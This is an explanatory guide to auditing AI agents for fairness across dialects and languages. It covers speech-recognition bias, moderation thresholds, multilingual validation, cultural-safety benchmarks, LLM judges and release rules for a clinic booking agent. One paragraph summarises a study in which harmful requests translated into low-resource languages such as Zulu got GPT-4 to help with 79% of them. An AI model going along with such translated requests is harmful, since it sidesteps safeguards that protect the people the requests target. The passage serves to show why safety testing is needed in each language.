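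Tests that use identical phrases cannot measure the effect of grammar, though, because they leave out sentences in which the grammar differs. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, compared one pronunciation feature with one grammatical feature in 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 speakers. The pronunciation feature was dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", and the grammatical feature was omitting "is" or "are", as in "they walking". When speakers omitted the verb, the error rate was 10 to 14 points higher in all five systems tested. A dropped consonant raised it by about three points at most, and mainly affected the word itself. When the two features occurred together, their effects seemed to add up without making each other worse.

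The comparison may exaggerate the difference because people who omit "is" probably use other AAE features in the same sentence, and those may cause some of the extra errors. A program detected the dropped consonants, but it agreed with one human annotator in 64% of cases and with another in only 41%. Such noisy labels tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. The systems were also small or fairly old.

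The two accounts are compatible if differences in pronunciation are common and differences in grammar are rarer but each cause more errors. In a sample of 150 clips, Koenecke and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 AAE pronunciation features and 0.5 AAE grammar features per 47 words.

To correct recognition errors caused by pronunciation, developers need recordings from many speakers of the language variety. To correct those caused by grammar and vocabulary, they also need text in the variety and transcripts that preserve phrases such as "they walking". If transcribers insert "are", the recogniser is trained to add words that speakers did not say.

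Adding a language model, which predicts likely words, can also help speech recognisers understand dialect speakers. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) found that this reduced a recogniser's mistakes on the words under study from 12,734 to 8,283. The share of mistakes that were confusions with similar-sounding words fell from 7.9% to 3.3%.

A speech recogniser can replace what a person said with words it predicts are more likely. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3, an OpenAI recogniser, turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens" for a speaker with an Indian accent. It added 495 words across 511 recordings with Indian accents, many of them in repetitive loops. A smaller version of Whisper added far fewer. Pauses also affected some accents far more than others, which a test using only tidy recordings would miss. When the researchers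 inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smallest Whisper model they tested made about four times as many errors on African accents, while its results for Canadians barely changed.

### Recordings, fine-tuning and training losses

The most direct way to improve speech recognition is to record the people it misunderstands. *Automatic Speech Recognition for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a project in which 250 Yorùbá speakers contributed more than 120 hours of speech. Fine-tuning an existing recogniser on these recordings cut its word error rate from 28% to 17%.

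Recordings of a company's existing customers can be misleading, because speakers whom a recogniser often misunderstands may slow down or change their accent, and others stop using it. Failure to understand requests is the most common reason people abandon voice assistants, according to *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (Seaborn, Sawa and Watanabe, 2024).

A developer with plenty of recordings but no dialect labels can use a classifier to find speech in a particular dialect. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) trained a classifier on a small amount of AAE speech and used it to select more training audio, although any AAE speech the classifier misses stays underrepresented in the training data.

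Fine-tuning can help even with a modest collection. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, used a collection of 40 hours of conversation and compared several training losses across 26 accents of English. For the largest Whisper model, the results were:

| Training | Average word error rate | Gap between best and worst accent |
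|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Worst-group loss alone | 33.3% | 37.6 points |
| Ordinary loss plus three fairness losses | 24.1% | 30.8 points |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The combined loss lowered the average error rate by another 2.6 points but did not narrow the gap. Before fine-tuning, the gap was 114 points, so the error rate for at least one accent exceeded 100% and the model must have been adding words. Some of the benefit may have come from reducing these additions. For Meta's Seamless models, the worst-group loss did better than ordinary fine-tuning, so developers have to compare the losses on their own system.

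The balanced loss that Bartelds and colleagues developed for speech recognition can work with little data. They trained on one to nine hours of speech for each language from each source. They tested on only ten minutes per language and source, so the exact size of their gains is less certain.

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a method for training when group labels are missing. A program clusters recordings by sound, and training gives more weight to the rare clusters. Developers should listen to some recordings from each cluster, because the program could be sorting them by microphone instead of accent.

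Activation steering, which made language models more consistent across dialects, has been disappointing for speech recognition. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) moved a recogniser's internal representation of a disadvantaged group towards that of a better-served one. Even in the nine selected reruns with a statistically reliable improvement, the disadvantaged group's error rate fell by less than one percentage point.

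### Confirming what the agent heard

All current speech recognisers can make harmful mistakes, so the agent should check important details before it acts. In the restaurant example, it could give the caller a chance to stop the change by saying, "I'll add your brother to Friday's table. Is that right?"

Suppose an agent gets an important detail wrong in 5% of requests from speakers of the standard variety and 15% of those from dialect speakers. If asking users to confirm the detail fixes 80% of the errors in both groups, 1% and 3% of requests still go wrong, and the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to two. But the agent also has to understand the correction. If dialect speakers can correct only half of the errors, 7.5% of their requests still go wrong.

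Short answers are particularly prone to recognition errors. *Decoding disparities* found that, in conversations between patients and nurses in home healthcare, one Amazon system had an error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37% on those of more than eleven. This was mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker, which matters less when one person talks to an agent. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* reports a problem that is more relevant to agents. Google and Amazon systems misrecognised sounds that mean yes or no, such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", in over 90% of cases.

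A button on the screen or a key on the phone avoids this. Where speech is the only option, the agent can ask a question whose answers sound different, such as "Should I add a guest or remove one?" Confirming every detail would be tiresome, so it makes sense to confirm only actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo.

Even with confirmation, dialect speakers in the example have to correct the agent three times as often as other speakers. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition failures also made African American users feel "othered".

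### Who decides what is abusive

Moderation filters learn from messages that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that in several widely used datasets, features of AAE were associated with labels such as "offensive". Models trained on these datasets learned the association, and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in AAE or its writer identified as African American.

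The researchers then changed the instructions to tell annotators when a tweet was in AAE, which made them significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets had not changed, so at least some of the original labels reflected a lack of context.

Annotators' beliefs also affect how they label toxicity. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would therefore block harmless messages from Black users and allow abuse against them.

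More recent tests, such as the filter tests by Deas and colleagues and the sentiment test in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, suggest that the problem persists. Detecting sentiment differs from detecting abuse, but a developer who uses a language model as a filter should expect similar inconsistency until tests show otherwise.

Reclaimed words are also difficult to moderate. Seaborn and colleagues point out that a filter may treat queer language as toxic when its speakers are using it to take back power. When they asked Americans and Japanese people to write conversations with an ideal voice assistant, the researchers kept the swear words, because an assistant has to recognise such language and respond appropriately. A filter often can't distinguish a friendly use from an attack from a single message, so it needs the surrounding conversation.

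Annotation instructions should ask whether the writer is attacking someone, not just whether a word could offend. They should also give annotators the earlier messages and say which dialect the text is in. Developers should recruit annotators who use that dialect and record how each of them voted. If only one of five annotators speaks the dialect, a majority vote can discard the only informed judgement.

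Biased labels can also hide the problem from an audit. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 100 of 1,000 harmless dialect messages as abusive, and the filter blocks exactly those 100. An audit that relies on these labels would find no errors, even though the filter blocked 10% of the harmless messages. Speakers of the dialect have to relabel the test messages before the audit can reliably measure how often the filter wrongly blocks them.

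### One threshold, unequal errors

A filter usually gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. Two rates describe its mistakes:

false alarm rate = harmless messages blocked / all harmless messages

miss rate = abusive messages allowed / all abusive messages

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and, for each kind of message, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The filter scores harmless dialect messages too high. In another language, which it knows poorly, it scores abusive messages too low. At a threshold of 0.60, the results are:

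| Group | Average score, harmless | Average score, abusive | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Dialect | 0.42 | 0.80 | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Other language | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.3% | 74.8% |

The filter applies the same threshold to everyone, but it wrongly blocks harmless messages in dialect five times as often as those in standard English. If 1% of messages in each group are abusive, about 71% of the blocked messages in standard English are harmless, compared with about 93% of those in dialect.

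Raising the threshold for dialect to 0.72 would lower its false alarm rate to 2.3%, but the share of abusive dialect messages the filter misses would rise from 9.1% to 29.7%. The targets of those messages may well be other dialect speakers. If the filter scored abusive dialect messages 0.12 too high as well, the higher threshold would miss only 9.1% of them, the same as for standard English. A developer therefore has to measure both rates before choosing a separate threshold.

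In the other language, the filter looks fair if you check only false alarms, but it misses three-quarters of the abuse. Bringing the miss rate down to 9.1% would require a threshold of 0.30, which would block half of all harmless messages. No threshold can fix this, because the filter hardly distinguishes abuse from harmless messages in that language.

Safeguards built mainly for English can fail in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. By trying each request in several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to help with 79% of the requests. The test measured the model's own refusals, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows why a low error rate in English is weak evidence of protection in Zulu.

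Translating messages into English before filtering them is an inexpensive first step, though it can lose insults and the reclaimed meanings of slurs. A lasting fix needs abusive and harmless examples that speakers of the language have labelled. Until developers have these examples, they can send uncertain cases to reviewers who know the language and let users appeal blocked messages.

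## Choosing validation data and deciding whether to release

Developers produce many versions of an agent because they save checkpoints during training and repeat the training with different language mixes, losses and correction modules. They use validation data to choose which version to keep, and the language of that data can change their choice.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Don't Use English Dev*, using multilingual BERT, an early language model. In ten runs, they trained it to sort English documents into categories, and from each run they kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy on English validation data. The ten checkpoints scored between 96.8% and 97.7% in English, but between 63.4% and 78.4% in French. A developer who looked only at the English results would have had no reason to choose the best checkpoint for French over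 the worst, which scored 15 points lower.

Keung and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints. English validation accuracy and Japanese test accuracy moved in the same direction in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Japanese validation data predicted the direction 98% of the time. They suspect that training on English alone made the model forget some of what it knew about other languages.

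Newer experiments also support validation in the languages an agent will serve. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) selected checkpoints by their loss on Arabic validation text. In models trained on both Arabic and English, accuracy at the selected checkpoint was on average only 0.6% below its peak. This selection did little harm to English performance, with a median shortfall of less than 0.4 points on an English test at every model size. *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks* (2025) chose a separate checkpoint for each of 36 languages, using a score that needs no labelled examples. In 29 of those languages, this came closer to the best available checkpoint than taking the last one did.

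Most companies release one version for everybody, so they have to compromise between languages. One way to do this is to calculate how far each version falls below the best score achieved in each language, and pick the version whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose version A is one point below the best in English and nine below in Swahili, while version B is two below in English and three below in Swahili. Although A scores higher in English, B is the better choice because its largest shortfall is three points rather than nine.

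This only works if there is enough validation data in each language. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of routing decisions in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language, which gives a margin of error of 11 to 19 points, and it advises against drawing conclusions about single languages. The type of message also matters. On text in one language, a multilingual model scored 77.3% and a version fine-tuned from English scored 73.6%, too close to rank reliably. On messages that mixed languages, the fine-tuned version scored 96.2% and the multilingual model 79.5%. Many bilingual people mix languages when they write, so developers who serve them need both kinds of message in their validation data.

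### Translated and local test sets

Developers often translate an English test because translation is cheap and gives the same questions in every language. The usual choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators examine 2,850 of its questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Western cultures accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and 84.9% of the questions that required regional knowledge concerned North America or Europe. The questions in one subject, on moral judgements, are explicitly about "moral standards in the US". A good score on that subject in Yoruba is evidence that a model can read Yoruba and knows American norms, but not that it can advise people in Ibadan.

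Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. An average of 5.7 models per language ranked differently on the sensitive questions than on the full sample, compared with 3.4 on the others. Part of this difference is expected, because the other questions make up 72% of the full sample. The advice to report the two sets separately is still sound, because developers can then see whether a high score depends on knowledge of the United States.

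A translated test can sometimes replace a local one. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For Swedish university entrance and professional exams, the rank agreement with translated MMLU was 0.89, so the two tests put about 19 of every 20 pairs of models in the same order. For facts about Sweden, it was 0.51, or about three pairs in four. After the researchers accounted for each model's size and general command of Swedish, the translated test added no significant information about the model's knowledge of Sweden. The test of Swedish facts was also the only one with open answers, so the format may explain part of the result.

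*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compared test scores with people's judgements of models. Scores on a test written in Chinese correlated at 0.68 with these judgements, while scores on two translations of MMLU correlated at 0.47 and 0.49.

Local questions don't guarantee a good test of conversation, however. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found a correlation of −0.26 between users' ratings and scores on INCLUDE, a collection of locally sourced exam questions. With only six model variants, the correlation is too imprecise to show a negative relationship, but it gives no sign of a useful positive one. Most errors on INCLUDE came from missing facts rather than misunderstood questions. The researchers propose translating an English text into another language and back, then comparing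 the result with the original. Scores on this test correlated at 0.94 with users' ratings in seven widely spoken languages.

Round-trip translation tests whether a model can write in a language, and the judge only has to read English. But it can miss distinctions that English lacks. If a model translates "This rice is tasty" into Swahili with *mchele* (uncooked rice), translating it back may well restore the original sentence and hide the mistake. A developer therefore also needs local questions to test knowledge, and speakers of the language to read what the agent writes.

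### Stereotypes that translated tests miss

Tests of social bias have the same weakness, because stereotypes differ between countries. For *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), six native speakers of Japanese wrote 152 short dialogues, each with a biased and an unbiased reply. In one, a user wants an opening line for a white exchange student. The biased reply offers a greeting in English, on the assumption that a white student must speak it, and the unbiased reply offers one in Japanese.

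Nine Japanese language models chose the unbiased reply 23% of the time on average, ranging from 13% to 33%. Guessing would give 50%, and Japanese speakers who had not written the dialogues reached 91%. On three bias tests adapted from English, the same models mostly scored from 50% to over 80%.

The writers tried each dialogue on GPT-4o, revised it up to three times if the model chose the unbiased reply, and kept it only if the model eventually chose the biased one. This filter partly explains the low scores, at least for models that share GPT-4o's weaknesses, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often these models are biased in ordinary use. The adapted tests had no such filter, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of Japanese content from the effect of choosing hard cases.

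JUBAKU is still strong evidence that a model can score well on an adapted test and have serious local failures. Developers can best use it to find such failures and to check that later versions do not repeat them. To estimate how often users will meet these failures, developers need a random sample of realistic requests.

### Why safety and cultural awareness need separate scores

A model can know about a custom and still fail to apply it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, wrote requests for ten countries in which a cultural problem is only a minor detail. For example, a user might ask for help with an event in South Korea and mention writing the guests' name tags in red ink, which is taboo there. The score counts only replies that engage with the request:

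cultural sensitivity rate = relevant replies that recognise the problem / all relevant replies

Ten leading models of early 2026 recognised the problem in 83.2% of cases on average when the researchers raised the customs directly, but in 49.9% when the problem was hidden in a larger task. The rate was 69.5% for the United States but only 37.7% for India and 38.5% for Türkiye. For the non-European languages, models did better when the requests were in English, so they seem to have some of the knowledge but to be less able to use it in the local language.

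Dev and colleagues help locate such failures by separating three steps: noticing that culture matters to a request, working out which culture applies, and answering well. The drop from 83.2% to 49.9% suggests that models often fail at the first step, which a test made up of direct questions would not detect.

Every scenario used for the score contains a problem, so a model that warned users about customs in every reply would score very well. Developers should add ordinary requests that need no warning and count how often the model gives one anyway.

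Choi and colleagues also measured how often models complied with harmful requests adapted to each country. Across the ten models, those that complied less also tended to be more culturally aware (a correlation of −0.74 between compliance and awareness). Most of this pattern came from three models with public weights. Among the other seven, the correlation was −0.27 and could easily be due to chance. Grok 4.20 complied with 30.6% of the harmful requests, fewer than several rivals, but recognised only 25.4% of the cultural problems, a weakness that a combined score would hide.

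A low compliance rate can also be misleading, because a model that does not understand a harmful request cannot help with it. Choi and colleagues therefore count irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those that complied less tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (correlation −0.81). This is partly because the two rates are shares of the same total. But four of the seven models that complied with fewer than 35% of requests gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals.

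Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests in each of two languages:

| | Helps | Refuses | Irrelevant reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 88 | 2 |
| Other language | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The agent helped with 10% of harmful requests in both languages, but in the second it understood only 40 of the 100 requests and helped with a quarter of those. If an update improved its command of that language and it treated the newly understood requests in the same way, it would help with 25 of the 100. A developer who had recorded only the 10% would not expect better language skills to make the agent more dangerous.

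### Testing over several turns

In most of these tests, the model replies only once, but people often reveal what matters gradually. In *CultureConverse*, Tan and colleagues tested 18 models in conversations with a simulated user who disclosed information in three to five stages. The tested model was given only the chat, while the model acting as judge was also given a hidden list of taboos and criteria for success. Each tested model completed 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in a local language, with simulated users from 58 East and Southeast Asian groups.

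The models' ranking depended on the measure. GPT-5 mini scored highest for helpfulness, averaging 4.28 out of 5, while GPT-5.4 most often avoided every listed taboo and safety problem, doing so in 91.0% of conversations compared with an average of 81.2% across all 18 models. For GPT-5 mini, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.165 points, with lower scores for groups such as Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia.

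GPT-5 mini also played the users, and it may imitate some groups less convincingly than others. Simulated conversations are a cheap way to compare many versions of an agent, but real members of the groups should hold some of the conversations before release.

### When a model can act as judge

Most developers cannot pay people to read 14,610 conversations, so they use a language model as judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention this method, but only 33 that used it to evaluate output in multilingual settings or languages with little data. Many relied on a single judge and accepted its results too readily. This is especially risky in small languages, where human raters are hard to find and the judge is least fluent.

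Tan and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5 mini, against ratings of 1,250 conversations by 42 people from the relevant regions, with three ratings per conversation. The judge came within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, while pairs of people came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is a lenient test on a five-point scale, since a judge that always gave 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. A consensus is also easier to match than one person's rating. The researchers consider the judge adequate for comparing models overall but not a replacement for experts on cultural questions.

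A judge can agree with people in most cases overall and still be unreliable for one group. Suppose an agent answers 90% of requests well in the standard variety and 70% in a dialect. The judge passes every good answer, but it also passes 10% of the bad answers to standard-variety requests and 60% of the bad answers to dialect requests, because it fails to detect the misunderstandings. The measured success rates are then 91% and 88%, a gap of three points instead of the actual 20. If 90% of the test conversations are in the standard variety, the judge still agrees with people in 97% of cases.

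To detect this, the developer draws a random sample of answers for each group and has several speakers rate them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Two error rates then matter for each group: the share of bad answers that the judge passes and the share of good answers that it fails. They also allow a correction:

true success rate = (judge's pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

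For the dialect, this gives (0.88 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.70. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the two error rates. If the sample contains few bad answers, the false pass rate will be very uncertain, and using the human ratings directly is safer. A judge is trustworthy for a group when its errors there are rare, similar to those for other groups, and no more frequent than disagreements between local raters.

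The language of the judge's instructions also affects its scores. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested judges in English, Spanish and Basque. Scores were more consistent when the scoring instructions stayed in English, even for answers in Spanish or Basque. Judges tended to score slightly too high, and fine-tuning larger ones on related data from another source could make them worse. In the test of instructions, GPT-4o had written each answer to deserve a particular score, so the results don't show whether the judges agree with Basque speakers.

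### A release procedure

Neither CNPEN nor the EU's AI Act says how good a result has to be before release, so the developer has to decide. The following procedure makes that decision explicit:

1. As in a preregistered audit, the developer fixes the groups and tasks in advance, and adds a minimum score for every group and the largest fall that any group may suffer compared with the current version.
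2. The developer uses validation data to choose a version and then tests that version once on fresh data. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 80%. On 1,000 validation requests, the luckiest will appear to reach about 82% if their errors are independent. Fresh data removes this illusion, but only until developers start using it to choose between versions.
3. The report of the results gives the worst-group result beside the average, with the number of test items and the margin of error for each group. It lists safety, cultural awareness and irrelevant replies separately.
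4. Speakers from each group read a sample of answers, including failures, and can block the release. Clear yes-or-no questions work best. In *XL-SafetyBench*, pairs of native speakers agreed on more than 92% of yes-or-no judgements but only moderately on rankings. All of them had a degree, so a developer should also recruit people who are more like the agent's users.
5. On the day of release, the developer publishes the results, the varieties that nobody tested, how the judge was checked, and the uses for which the agent is unsuitable.

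### When the average rises and one group falls

Suppose a clinic in Munich has an agent that books appointments, and its developer wants to replace it with a new version. The developer has set two rules in advance. The 95% interval for each group's success rate must lie above 70%, and the interval for the change since the current version must exclude a fall of more than three points. Both versions handle the same 1,000 fresh requests from each group:

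| Group | Share of requests | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Turkish | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| Bavarian | 10% | 82% | 83% |
| Arabic | 5% | 76% | 70% |
| Average over all requests | | 85.6% | 89.5% |

The average rises by almost four points, while the worst-group result falls from 76% to 70%. In Arabic, the new version succeeds on 40 requests that the current one failed and fails on 100 that the current one handled. The calculation for matched pairs, applied to two versions of the agent instead of two versions of a text, gives a fall of 6 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 8.3. The new version's success rate in Arabic has an interval from about 67% to 73%. The new version breaks both rules, so the developer should not release it to Arabic speakers.

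A serious argument for releasing it anyway is that, per 10,000 requests, it would prevent 420 failures among the other groups and cause 30 more among Arabic speakers. But those 30 would affect the people who already get the worst service, and the developer set the rules to stop a large group's gains from offsetting a small group's losses.

The developer can avoid the trade-off by keeping the current version for people who choose Arabic and giving the new one to the other three groups. The average then rises to 89.8%, higher than if everyone got the new version. This is the right decision for now, but it widens the gap between German and Arabic from 12 points to 17. The developer should set a date for repairing the Arabic version and give Arabic speakers an easy way to reach a member of staff. After the repair, it should retest all four groups on fresh requests, because a fix for one group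 can harm another, as fine-tuning on the worst-served personas did.

If the clinic could run only one version, it should keep the current one until the repair is finished, unless the current one has a dangerous fault, such as sending emergencies to a waiting list. In that case, the clinic should install the new version and have staff handle requests in Arabic.

### Monitoring after launch

Users will make requests that no test included, and a provider may update the underlying model. An alarm based on the average would be of little use to the clinic, because if success in Arabic fell from 76% to 60%, the overall rate would drop by only 0.8 percentage points. The developer needs a separate alarm for each group, with a fixed threshold that triggers a return to the previous version.

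Complaints are an unreliable way to find errors because the worst-served users may not make any. The agent's confidence is unreliable too. In *PolyRoute*, the multilingual model made 73 errors and was at least 90% confident in 17 of them, so a team that reviewed only uncertain cases would have missed nearly a quarter of the errors. It is better to review a random sample of conversations from each group, with users' permission, and to sample small groups more heavily. Speakers from each group should rate some of these conversations to check that the automated judge still works.

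Tan and colleagues call for local expert review, continuous community feedback and deliberate attempts to make the agent fail in its particular setting. Speakers who report a problem should learn what the developer did about it, and with their consent, the developer can add their examples to the next validation set. The developer then has to collect new test data, because the team will have seen these examples while fixing the agent.
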